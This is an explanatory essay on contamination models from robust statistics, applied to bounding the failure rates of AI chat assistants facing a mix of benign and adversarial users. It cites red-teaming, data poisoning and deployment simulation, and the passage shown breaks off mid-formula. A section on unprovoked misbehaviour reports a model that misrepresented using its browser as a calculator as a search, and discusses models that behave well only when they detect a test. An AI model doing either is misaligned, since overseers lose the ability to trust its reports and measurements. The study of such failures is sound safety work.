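# Contamination models for AI guarantees: populations of benign and adversarial users

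## Average-case and worst-case guarantees, and the population between them

A contamination model describes a population in which most cases follow a known pattern and a small share may be anything. Statisticians have used such models since Peter Huber's 1964 paper, mostly to protect estimates against a few bad records in a data set. The users of a public AI model form a similar population. Most want something ordinary, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, but a few try to make the model do something it should not. Anyone who guarantees that the model is safe has to say which of these users the guarantee covers.

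A guarantee here is a claim that a system's failure rate stays below a given level, with stated assumptions and a stated confidence. A failure is an output or action that breaks a rule fixed in advance, such as a rule against revealing one customer's address to another. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the system fails. The same system may fail once in a million times on one stream of inputs and half the time on another, so a guarantee has to specify its distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs can arrive and how probable each one is.

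For example, the probability that Face ID unlocks an iPhone for someone other than its owner depends on who tries. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the probability is below 1 in 1 million for "a random person in the population". The quoted phrase specifies the distribution. Apple warns that a false match is more likely for twins and siblings who look like the owner, and for children under 13. The figure does not apply to a thief who has made a mask from the owner's photographs.

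The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies fingerprint and face readers. Its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) sets separate limits for ordinary impostors and deliberate attacks. Depending on the level of certification, a reader may accept at most 1% or 0.01% of "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own face or finger, and at most 15% or 7% of deliberate attacks, such as those with a fake finger. At the strictest level, the permitted rate for attacks is 700 times the rate for zero-effort impostors. The laboratory measures the attack rate using only the kinds of attack it tries, so an attacker with a better technique may succeed more than 7% of the time. Combining the two limits into one failure rate for everyone who tries the reader would require knowing what share of them are attackers.

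### A chat assistant with 10 million conversations a day

Suppose a chat assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, almost all of them benign. Inputs from users who are not trying to make it fail follow the benign distribution, even if those inputs are rude, confused or very strange. Inputs from users who are trying to make it fail follow the adversarial distribution, which nobody knows in advance and which those users may choose in response to the system. The adversarial fraction is the share of cases that come from the adversarial distribution. If each conversation counts as a case and one in 10,000 is adversarial, the assistant faces 1,000 adversarial conversations a day. Counting accounts or messages instead would give a different fraction.

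Some symbols will save words. Write B for the benign distribution, A for the adversarial distribution and ε for the adversarial fraction. Chat assistants usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a failure on one run and none on the next. Let p(x) be the probability that the assistant fails on input x. Then:

- the benign failure rate b is the average of p(x) over B;
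- the adversarial failure rate a is the average of p(x) over A;
- the worst-input failure rate s is the highest value of p(x) over all inputs an adversary is able to send.

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so a is never above s. The same is true of b, as long as adversaries can send whatever ordinary users can.

### Typical use

Under the average-case standard, a system is acceptable if failures are rare on typical use, which for the assistant means a small b. This standard is attractive because a developer can check it by sampling. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar check at OpenAI. Before a release, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and counts how often the new replies show one of a list of undesired behaviours. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the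 rates forecast this way differed from those observed after release by a median factor of 1.5.

OpenAI does not expect the sampling method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million conversations a day, even if each held a single message, a failure just below that rate would happen about 50 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about once a day, and a test run of a million conversations would have roughly a one in ten chance of including it.

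More data lowers the floor but does not protect against attackers. Suppose that a certain odd string of characters always makes the assistant fail, and that ordinary users type it once in a billion conversations. The string adds one billionth to b. Benign users would run into it about once every 100 days, and the assistant could still meet any realistic average-case target. Then someone posts the string on a forum, and a thousand people paste it in the same afternoon. The assistant fails every time, but the average-case guarantee still holds because b is an average over benign users only. OpenAI accepts this limit and presents the simulation as a complement to adversarial evaluations and red-teaming (having people attack the model on purpose).

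### Every permitted input

Under the worst-case standard, no permitted input causes a failure. A developer who could establish this would need no assumptions about users, because an upper limit on s also limits a and b. A language model usually cannot achieve a failure probability of zero, because it normally gives every possible next word, and therefore every forbidden reply, some positive probability. The workable version of the standard is a small upper limit on s.

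Even that is rarely provable for a large neural network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which programs try to prove or refute stated properties of neural networks. In one example from the rules, a program receives a classifier of handwritten digits, a single input image and a limit on how far the image may change, and must determine whether any change within the limit alters the classification. Programs have up to six hours for a whole set of such problems. After seven rounds, Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

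A chat assistant must handle far more than small changes to one picture. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier limited to querying the model must, in the worst case, make a number of queries proportional to the number of texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are 10^100 possible messages of just 20 tokens.

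For images, a verifier can avoid this problem by reasoning about all the slightly altered copies of a picture together, as one continuous region. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that sequences of tokens don't form continuous regions like this, and that exact solvers need too much computation to be usable on deep transformers, the type of network behind chat assistants.

Some facts about large language models can still be proved. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute proven bounds on the failure probability for one prompt at a time. Their program builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unresolved branch, and checks each finished reply automatically. If the replies that pass the check hold 90% of the probability and those that fail hold 4%, the true failure probability for that prompt lies between 4% and 10%, and further search narrows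 the range. They tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They also classed a prompt as risky if the probability of a reply that passes the check fell below a chosen threshold. After drawing prompts at random from a stated distribution of adversarial contexts, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the distribution was risky on every task and every model.

Results about single prompts, though, give only lower bounds on s. If one prompt has a proven failure probability of 30%, then s is at least 30%. An upper bound on s needs a proof that covers every prompt anyone could send. The proofs also hold only relative to the checker, as Wadhwa and colleagues note, because harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

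According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), a paper on verifying one component of transformers, the guarantees available for models of the size now in use concern filters wrapped around the model, distributions of prompts, test suites, or records of the actions a system takes. They do not cover the worst-case behaviour of the network itself. A developer who needs a value of s that no future attack can overturn will therefore mostly have to assume one, and only s = 1 is safe to assume without further argument.

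### The population in between

The same two extremes appear in a simpler problem from learning theory. A program sees numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time, and guesses whether each is above a hidden cut-off. After each guess, it learns the right answer. If the numbers arrive at random, the range that could contain the cut-off shrinks quickly, and errors become rare. But an adversary who picks every number from inside that range can keep forcing errors indefinitely. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) use thresholds like this one to show how far apart the two settings are. They write that methods for purely random data tend to break when adversarial examples appear, while assuming that all data are adversarial gives bounds so pessimistic that they are often vacuous in practice.

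One model between the average case and the worst case is a stream in which most examples come from a fixed distribution and an adversary injects the others, without the learner knowing which are which. The learner may decline to answer, and is not penalized for declining on an injected example. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, observe that many real streams look like this, and prove that knowing the fixed distribution can greatly reduce errors. For the simplest families of rules, a learner that knows the distribution can keep its errors growing like the logarithm of the number of rounds. For at least one such family, the errors of a learner that does not know the distribution must grow like the square root. Over 10 million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 16 errors versus about 3,200. A chat assistant is not shown the correct answer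 after each reply, so these rates do not carry over to it. Still, the result is a reason to put effort into knowing the benign population B well, even when the adversarial population A cannot be predicted.

For the assistant, the population in between is a mixture in which a share 1 − ε of conversations come from B and a share ε from A. A mixed guarantee bounds the failure rate over this whole population by (1 − ε)b + εs. It uses s instead of a because a is only the success rate of attackers' current methods, and they can switch to better ones.

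A made-up example shows why all three matter. With b at 1 in 100,000, benign users see about 100 failures a day. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and s = 1, adversarial users may add up to 1,000. The average-case standard alone counts only the 100 benign failures. Under the worst-case standard, we learn only that there is always some input that makes the assistant fail, whether it has ten attackers a day or a million.

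### What the adversarial part leaves out

"Adversarial" here describes users, and the arbitrary part of the mixture covers only what adversarial users send. A model can also misbehave unprovoked, and any misbehaviour with ordinary users counts towards b. OpenAI found an unprovoked case in GPT-5.1, which it calls calculator hacking, where the model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

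Calculator hacking was also hard to forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's account, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 but observed 35.2. They trace most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. An error of this size in b carries over almost in full to a mixed guarantee, because b applies to nearly the whole population, and a generous allowance for ε does not protect against it.

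The same holds for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Its measured b would be too low, even with no adversarial users. Realistic test material reduces this concern somewhat. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as looking like an evaluation, compared with almost 100% for traditional, mostly synthetic tests.

### Published guarantees of this form

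A short search found no AI developer that states a guarantee in exactly this form, with a benign rate, a rate under attack and an adversarial fraction in one bound. The search covered OpenAI's account of deployment simulation, the paper behind it and one query of a preprint archive, but not other developers' system cards or safety frameworks, so such a guarantee may well exist.

OpenAI's rates come closest to values of b. They are failure rates on a uniform sample of eligible traffic, and OpenAI keeps adversarial testing separate and gives no figure that combines the two. The rates are not exactly values of b, because the sampling does not sort users by intent and some of the sampled conversations may be attacks. Williams and colleagues also exclude temporary chats, traffic from business customers and the API, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not allow their data to be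 used for model improvement. Someone planning an attack might well prefer one of those routes, in which case the sample contains a smaller share of adversarial conversations than the service as a whole.

The query did find contamination models in related work. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) applies one to distinguishing machine-written text from human text. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) has a more closely related model, in which a fixed share of a panel of voters are adversaries who always vote against the honest decision. If honest voters support that decision 60% of the time and 10% of the panel is adversarial, support falls to 0.9 × 60%, or 54%. This is the same calculation as for a mixed guarantee with worst-case adversaries, applied to a vote instead of a developer's model.

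## The epsilon-contamination model and its stronger relatives

In the ε-contamination model, each case comes from the distribution

P = (1 − ε)B + εA,

where B and ε are fixed and A may be any distribution at all. For any set E of inputs, such as all messages in Icelandic, the formula means that P(E) = (1 − ε)B(E) + εA(E). The model is the whole collection of distributions P that arise in this way, one for each choice of A. A guarantee stated in the model has to hold for every one of them.

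*Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) describes the same model using a coin flip for each case. The coin comes up "adversarial" with probability ε. If it does, the case is drawn from A, and otherwise from B. The flips are independent, and the statistician does not see them. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (Wang and Tan, 2021) stresses that the bad cases need not look unusual, because A may put its probability exactly where B does. For example, an attacker's first message to a chat assistant can be word for word what a chemistry student would ask.

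We can also check whether a distribution P belongs to the model without mentioning A. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives the condition that P(x) must be at least (1 − ε)B(x) for every input x. If this holds, P − (1 − ε)B is never negative and sums to ε, so dividing it by ε gives a valid A. The adversary can therefore make any input more common, but cannot reduce any input's probability by more than a fraction ε of its value under B.

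### Huber's problem

Peter Huber introduced this model in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), which he wrote as a postdoc at Berkeley (Buja and Künsch, *A Conversation with Peter Huber*, 2008). *Reflexive Measurement* (2022) quotes the question he started from, which he asked without attackers in mind: "What happens if the true distribution deviates slightly from the assumed one?" Even a slight deviation can make the sample mean a very poor estimate.

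Suppose someone weighs an object five times and gets 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 grams. The mean and the median are both 100. If a misplaced decimal point turns the last reading into 10,200, the mean jumps to about 2,120, but the median is still 100. If the error had instead made the last reading far too low, the median would have dropped only to 99.

Huber looked for estimates of the clean part that a few arbitrary observations could not spoil, and found a family that lies between the mean and the median. Each reading can be pictured as pulling the estimate towards itself. The pull grows without limit as distance increases for the mean, and is the same at every distance for the median. For Huber's estimators, it grows with distance up to a cap and then stays constant. With a cap of 2 grams, the pulls on an estimate of 100 are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which cancel, and the last pull is 2 whether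 the reading is 102 or 10,200. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid.

The breakdown point, a standard measure used in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (Dalalyan and Minasyan, 2020), is roughly the largest proportion of outliers an estimator can tolerate before its error becomes unbounded. It is one half for the median and zero for the mean, because a single bad record can move the mean arbitrarily far. No method can do better than one half in general, because an adversary who controls half the data can mix two distributions so evenly that nobody could tell which was the clean one.

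Even a small ε can make the clean mean impossible to determine if the clean distribution may be anything. An example from Bahng and Zhang's (2026) lecture notes, *Robust Statistics*, can be put into numbers. Suppose 99% of the records are 0 and 1% are 10. The tens may be contamination, in which case the clean mean is 0, or they may be genuine, in which case it is 0.1. No amount of data will settle which is true, and if the odd records were a million instead of 10, the two candidate means would be 0 and 10,000. Huber avoided this difficulty by assuming that the clean distribution was normal (bell-shaped), so genuine values far from the centre had to be extremely rare. Nobody has a comparable formula for the conversations people have with a chat assistant.

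### What the adversary may do

Later work gave the adversary other powers. In the four models below, n is the number of cases.

| Model | What the adversary may do | An example at a chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Huber | Supply each case with probability ε, drawn from A | Attackers open their own accounts and arrive independently of one another |
| Fixed number | Supply εn of the n cases, drawn from A | A red team writes exactly 100 of the 1,000,000 conversations in a test set |
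| Total variation | Replace B by any distribution within distance ε of it | Thieves take over accounts and choose whose |
| Strong contamination | Read all n cases, then replace εn of them | An employee edits the log from which the developer calculates failure rates |

In Huber's model the number of adversarial cases is random. With the assistant's ε of 1 in 10,000, the average is 1,000 a day, and on about 19 days in 20 the number will fall between 940 and 1,060. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that the number has no firm upper limit. Bateni and Dalalyan show that this can make the expected error of every estimator infinite, because there is always a tiny chance that at least half the sample is adversarial, and the error in that case is unbounded if the quantity being estimated is unbounded.

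Fixing the number of bad cases removes this problem and loses little in large samples. For any estimator, Bateni and Dalalyan bound the expected error in Huber's model by the sum of two terms. The first is the expected error when the number of bad cases is fixed and ε is doubled. The second is the worst possible error multiplied by e^(−nε/3). For a full day of the assistant's traffic, nε is 1,000 and the multiplier is about 10^−145. For a test set of 10,000 conversations, nε is 1 and the multiplier is 0.72, which makes the bound useless.

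Independence of the coin flips is a strong assumption, and it fails when a thousand people paste the same attack from a forum. Bateni and Dalalyan describe a more general model in which the adversarial cases may depend on one another in any way, provided the adversary plans them without seeing the benign ones. If ε is the long-run share of adversarial cases, this kind of dependence doesn't change a service's long-run average failure rate, but it makes the bad days much worse. A guarantee about each day can therefore fail even when a guarantee about the average holds.

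### Total variation, and removing benign users

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If B gives Icelandic messages a probability of 1% and P gives them 0.5%, the distance is at least half a percentage point. Bahng and Zhang also give an equivalent definition that is often easier to use. If we draw a case from B and a case from P jointly, so that the two agree as often as possible, the total variation distance is the probability that they differ. This distance is the share of cases that someone would have to change to turn B into P.

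Every distribution in Huber's model lies within total variation distance ε of B, because P − B = ε(A − B) and no event's probability can differ by more than 1 between A and B. But a distribution within ε of B may fall outside the model, because it can give some events less than 1 − ε times their probability under B.

Account takeover shows how Huber's model differs from contamination measured by total variation distance. If thieves take over benign accounts independently of what the owners would have sent, the remaining benign traffic still follows B, and the population fits Huber's model. Now suppose that 1% of benign conversations are in Icelandic, and that thieves take over half of the accounts behind them and write in English. This changes 0.5% of conversations, so the total variation distance is 0.005. But Icelandic conversations are now half as likely, so Huber's condition P(x) ≥ (1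 − ε)B(x) requires an ε of at least 0.5. A developer who uses Huber's model with ε = 0.005 has assumed that such a takeover can't happen.

For a failure rate, the total variation model gives a simple bound. Failure is an event, and moving from B to P changes the probability of any event by at most ε. The failure rate under P is therefore at most

min(1, b + ε).

The adversary gets closest to this bound by removing conversations in which the assistant never fails and adding ones in which it always does. If the worst-input failure rate s is below 1, the bound becomes b + εs, because the added conversations fail at a rate of at most s and the removed ones failed at a rate of at least zero.

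With s = 1, Huber's model gives (1 − ε)b + ε, which is smaller by εb. With the b and ε of the earlier example, the two bounds are 1,100 and 1,099.99 failures a day, a difference of one failure every 100 days. The two models have completely different implications for the Icelandic conversations, but a developer who wants only an upper limit on the overall failure rate can use the more permissive one and get a bound that is almost as tight.

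The choice matters more when the developer is measuring failures. Suppose a log of a million conversations contains 10 failures. Someone who can only add 10 conversations can lower the measured failure rate slightly, from 10 in 1,000,000 to 10 in 1,000,010, but someone who can replace 10 conversations can replace all the failures and lower the rate to zero.

### Strong contamination

Dalalyan and Minasyan present the strong contamination model as a game in which an adversary inspects the clean data and alters a share ε of them before the statistician sees anything. Bahng and Zhang add that the adversary knows which algorithm the statistician will run and has unlimited computing power. They describe this as a natural model of data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious examples in a training set.

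Most people who attack a chat service have much less power than this, because they can't read other users' conversations before sending their own. A malicious browser extension might come close if it read each conversation and then decided which ones to rewrite. An employee with access to the logs would come closer.

Strong contamination includes the fixed-number model, since an adversary who can read the sample can also ignore it. It includes the total variation model only approximately. To imitate a distribution at distance ε from B, the adversary pairs each draw from B with a draw from that distribution and changes only the cases where the two disagree. There are at most εn disagreements on average, but a particular sample may have more. Bahng and Zhang show that the probability of more than 2εn disagreements shrinks exponentially as εn grows. In a large sample, then, a method that withstands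 strong contamination at 2ε will nearly always withstand a total variation shift of ε.

The names of these models are easy to confuse. Bahng and Zhang write that strong contamination is "also known as Huber contamination", but Huber's adversary neither sees the sample nor removes anything from it. Readers of a theorem about "Huber contamination" therefore have to check which adversary it covers.

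### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

An oblivious adversary chooses A before the cases are drawn. It may know B and exactly how the statistician will analyse the data, but not which cases will be drawn. An adaptive adversary chooses after seeing the sample. It can do anything an oblivious adversary can, apart from small random differences in the number of bad cases. Theorists have asked how much this extra knowledge helps the adversary.

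In general, seeing the data before corrupting it helps an adversary only a limited amount, provided that the statistician can collect more data. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove this with a simple procedure. The statistician starts with a method that needs n records and works against the oblivious adversary. They collect a much larger set of m records, which the adaptive adversary corrupts, then draw n of those records at random and run the original method on them. The adversary must choose its corruptions before knowing which records will be drawn.

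A toy case shows why the proof needs care. Let the clean data be fair coin flips, and let the adversary change up to half of them. An adaptive adversary can see which face is more common in the sample and change every other record to match. The result is all heads or all tails, each with probability one half. Independent draws from a single distribution fixed in advance can't behave this way, but an oblivious adversary who first tosses a coin to choose between "always heads" and "always tails" would produce exactly this result. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every adaptive adversary looks nearly the same as an oblivious one who picks a plan at random. At least one of those plans must be at least as harmful as the average, so a method that withstands all of them also withstands the adaptive adversary.

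Subsampling can require an enormous amount of data. Their bound on m grows like n⁴(ln d)²/δ⁴, where d is the number of different things the adversary can turn one record into and δ is the permitted difference in the probability of any outcome. Suppose the method needs n = 1,000 records, each one of the 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens. Then n⁴ is 10^12, ln d is about 230, and even without the constant and the δ term the bound is about 5 × 10^16 records. At 10 million conversations a day, collecting them would take about 15 million years. This is only an upper bound, and the true requirement may be far lower, so I would read the theorem as showing what is possible in principle. Blanc and Valiant still suggest that practitioners try subsampling if they are unsure which adversary they face. They also conclude that hiding a data set from the adversary does not add much robustness.

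Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. In one of their examples, the task is to estimate how many different values a source produces when all of them are equally likely and the adversary may delete records. With a million possible values, this takes roughly a thousand records against an oblivious adversary and roughly a million against an adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a sample of a thousand, the evidence consists of a few repeated values, which an adaptive adversary can see and delete.

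When records can take infinitely many values, the equivalence can fail altogether. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate from enough data when an oblivious adversary adds records, but from no amount of data when an adaptive adversary does. They call the problem somewhat contrived. Their result is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's bound, which becomes infinite when d does. Messages of limited length are finite in number, so the bound stays finite for a chat service, even if d is astronomically large.

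Vallinayagam and colleagues get a much tighter result for a narrower task, deciding which of two known distributions a sample came from. A service might do this to tell whether a week's traffic follows its usual pattern or that of a known fraud campaign. The standard test adds up the evidence from each case, and the robust version, which Huber introduced in 1965, caps the evidence that any one case can contribute. An adaptive adversary who replaces εn cases can therefore move the total by at most εn times the width of the capped range. An oblivious adversary with a slightly larger ε does about as much damage on average. Up to a constant factor, the amount of data the tester needs against an adaptive adversary at ε lies between the amounts it needs against oblivious adversaries at 0.99ε and 1.01ε.

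A slight change in ε can matter a great deal, so that doesn't always make adaptivity almost irrelevant. The same paper contains pairs of distributions for which a tiny increase in ε multiplies the data needed by a factor that grows without limit as ε shrinks. It also contains pairs for which a test designed for slightly too small an ε has two error probabilities that add up to nearly 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. So a developer who knows ε only roughly may have more to worry about than one whose adversary has seen the data.

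All of these results are about an adversary who has seen a data set. People who attack a live assistant usually see its replies instead, and they can rephrase a request after each refusal. Subsampling does not help against them, because a failure harms someone whether or not the developer later includes that conversation in an analysis.

### Protecting an estimate and bounding behaviour

Huber treated A as a nuisance, and Bateni and Dalalyan use that word for both A and ε, because the statistician wants to learn about the clean distribution. A developer who calculates b from mixed logs has the same aim. But a guarantee about a deployed system must also cover what the system does when the inputs come from A.

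Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish the two fields by when the data change. In robust statistics, the contamination happens before the decision, and the statistician tries to undo it. In distributionally robust optimization, the data change after the decision, and the aim is to choose something that performs tolerably under the worst change within a stated set. Releasing a model is a decision of the second kind, because the developer fixes the model before the users arrive. In these terms, the mixed guarantee (1 − ε)b + εs is the highest failure rate that any choice of A can produce once the model is fixed.

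Huber's remedy also helps less with failure rates than with weights. Each record is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so there are no extreme values, and one bad record among n can move the average by at most 1/n. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that for such data the ordinary average is as good as any other method, up to a constant factor, even when the adversary has seen the sample. An error of order ε remains however much data is collected. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 100,000, that error could be ten times b, the quantity the developer wants to measure.

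Even if the developer learned b exactly, they could predict the 100 or so failures a day that benign users would see, but they would know nothing more about the 1,000 adversarial conversations. The developer can't disregard a conversation in which an attacker obtained a customer's address the way Huber could disregard the reading of 10,200 once he knew the object's weight.

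## What a mixed guarantee promises

A mixed guarantee puts one upper limit on a system's failure rate across all its users, including attackers. It requires no assumption about what the attackers will send.

The failure rate of the population is the average of p(x), the probability of failure on input x, over the mixture P = (1 − ε)B + εA. An average over a mixture is the same mixture of the separate averages, so

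failure rate = (1 − ε)b + εa.

Attackers can raise a by switching methods, but never above s, the failure probability of the worst input they can send. Putting s in place of a gives the guarantee:

failure rate ≤ (1 − ε)b + εs.

No smaller limit would be safe, because the failure rate can reach this one. Suppose one message makes the assistant fail with probability s, and every adversarial user sends it. Then a equals s, and the failure rate is exactly (1 − ε)b + εs. The rate falls if some of them send something less effective, so the worst adversarial distribution is a single message that they all send, such as a string copied from a forum.

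The guarantee combines an average-case claim about benign users with a worst-case claim about one input, where the worst-case claim is weighted by ε. At ε = 0 only the average-case claim remains, and at ε = 1 only the worst-case claim remains.

### Ten benign failures a day and ten thousand adversarial ones

If the assistant with 10 million conversations a day becomes ten times more reliable with ordinary users but has ten times as many adversarial conversations, b falls to 1 in 1,000,000 and ε rises to 1 in 1,000 conversations. That makes 10,000 adversarial conversations a day.

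With s = 1, the bound is 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 1, or about 1.001 in 1,000. Benign users see about 10 failures a day, and adversarial users may cause 10,000. If the developer can show that no input succeeds more than 1% of the time, then s = 0.01 and the bound drops to about 1.1 in 100,000. Benign users still see about 10 failures a day, but adversarial users cause at most about 100.

The adversarial term is larger than the benign term whenever εs exceeds (1 − ε)b, which is approximately b because ε is small. With s = 1, the two terms are about equal when ε is 1 in 1,000,000, or ten adversarial conversations a day. With s = 0.01, they are about equal at a thousand a day.

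Halving b would reduce the assistant's failures by 5 a day, while halving s from 1 to 0.5 would lower the possible total by 5,000. As developers make their models more reliable in ordinary use, b falls and fewer attackers are enough to account for most of the bound.

A developer can also start from a target and work backwards. For a target failure rate T, the formula allows

s ≤ (T − (1 − ε)b) / ε.

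If T is 1 in 100,000, which is 100 failures a day, s may be at most about 0.009. The allowance depends heavily on ε:

| Adversarial fraction of conversations | Adversarial conversations a day | Highest s that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.0009 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 9 in 1,000,000 or fewer | 90 or fewer | 1 |

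So a developer who is unsure of ε by a factor of ten is also unsure, by about the same factor, how well the model must resist attack. Perfect behaviour with benign users (b = 0) would hardly loosen that requirement. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the allowed s would rise only from 0.009 to 0.01.

Suppose a red team makes the assistant fail in 0.5% of its attempts. Someone forecasting next month's failures could reasonably set a at 0.005 and expect about 60 a day, which is within the target. But a guarantee has to use s, which may be much higher.

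### Linear-vacuous mixtures

Imprecise probability is the study of people who work with a set of probability distributions because they cannot settle on one. Researchers in this field also use the ε-contamination model, for which *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) gives "linear-vacuous mixture" as a synonym.

Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, define the mixture in terms of bets, following the statistician Peter Walley. A gamble f is a reward that depends on an uncertain outcome. A person's lower prevision for f is the highest price they would pay for it, and their upper prevision is the lowest price at which they would sell it. In a linear-vacuous mixture, the lower prevision is

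(1 − δ)P₀(f) + δ inf f,

where P₀(f) is the ordinary expected value of f and inf f is its lowest possible value. The linear part takes the known distribution at face value. The vacuous part assumes nothing except which outcomes are possible. For the upper prevision, the highest possible value of f replaces the lowest. Now write ε for δ, take expected values over B, and let f be p(x). The upper prevision is then (1 − ε)b + εs, the mixed guarantee.

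Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays $1,000 for every conversation in which the assistant fails, and the insurer knows B and ε but nothing about A. With s = 1, it must charge about $1.00 per conversation to be sure of breaking even on average. It would pay only about a tenth of a cent to buy the same policy, because the adversarial users might send nothing that works. More data about ordinary users would not narrow the gap between the two prices, which comes entirely from not knowing A.

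Nakharutai and colleagues also state a general version of the argument about the single copied message. A lower prevision that meets Walley's standard of consistency always takes its value at an extreme point of the set of distributions that defines it. When the set contains every distribution, the extreme points are the distributions that put all their probability on one outcome.

Contamination is only one way to surround a known distribution with a set of alternatives, and the choice matters a good deal here. *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019) compares several, including the pari-mutuel model, in which an event's probability can grow by at most a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.001, the assistant's failure rate could rise from 1 in a million to 1.001 in a million, which adds one failure every 100 days. Under contamination with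 an ε of 0.001, daily failures can rise from 10 to 10,010, because any event, however rare under B, can reach a probability of at least ε. Attackers look for inputs that are rare under B and make the assistant fail, so a model that only multiplies small probabilities would miss them.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far a distribution has moved, has a similar limitation. It is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) shows that the worst distribution within a given divergence multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. An input with an old probability of zero therefore stays at zero, so no guarantee of this kind covers an attack string that no ordinary user would ever type.

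### Doubting a belief and counting attackers

Bayesian statisticians came to the formula because they doubted their priors. A prior is a distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, and the prior is often the most uncertain input. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) replaces the single prior π₀ with all priors of the form (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where q is a contaminating distribution and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst considers possible.

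One of their problems is to find how far an analyst's conclusions can vary over such a class. For example, suppose the odd string that always causes a failure appears in one benign conversation in a billion. If the benign failure rate b is one in a million, the string accounts for one benign failure in a thousand. A developer who learns that a failure has occurred, but not what the user typed, would put the chance that the string caused it at 0.1% based on B alone. With an ε of 1 in 1,000 and no limit on A, that chance could be anywhere from one in a million, if attackers all use some other successful input, to 99.9%, if they all use this one. A small contamination can therefore bound the failure rate quite well but leave the cause of any one failure highly uncertain.

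Robust Bayesians often avoid such wide ranges by restricting q. Watson and Holmes describe this as usual practice and give single-peaked distributions as an example. Sivaganesan and Berger work out the ranges for that case. The restriction makes sense when q describes beliefs, since few people are certain of one exact value. But a guarantee that used it would not cover the most realistic attack, in which a thousand people paste the same string and so put all their weight on one point.

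The meaning of ε also changes. For Berger and Berliner it is a degree of doubt, whereas in a mixed guarantee it is a share of conversations, which someone could count if users' intentions were visible. A developer may well have both, but adding them together causes problems. Suppose the developer is 99% confident in the evidence behind a guarantee of 1 in 100,000. If the remaining 1% of doubt counted as contamination with s = 1, the combined bound would exceed 1 in 100, and nothing the developer did about attacks could bring it below that. It is clearer to state the confidence level separately, as long as readers remember that there is a 1% chance that the evidence is misleading, in which case the guarantee sets no limit.

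The worst-case half of the formula uses Abraham Wald's minimax rule. As Watson and Holmes present it, the rule tells a decision maker to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, as if playing against a malevolent Nature who moves second. They object that this treats every situation with extreme pessimism and ignores evidence about which states of the world are plausible. The objection seems right for weather or disease, where no opponent is choosing the worst case. But people who attack a chat assistant do move second, and they do look for the worst input. The mixed guarantee applies Wald's pessimism to them and ordinary evidence to everyone else, which answers most of the objection if ε is roughly right.

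### When a rate is the wrong thing to promise

For some failures, a single occurrence is already too many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how to predict the failures of a deployed model from a much smaller test, and for high-stakes risks they ask whether the model will fail even once. If query i has failure probability pᵢ, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

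1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

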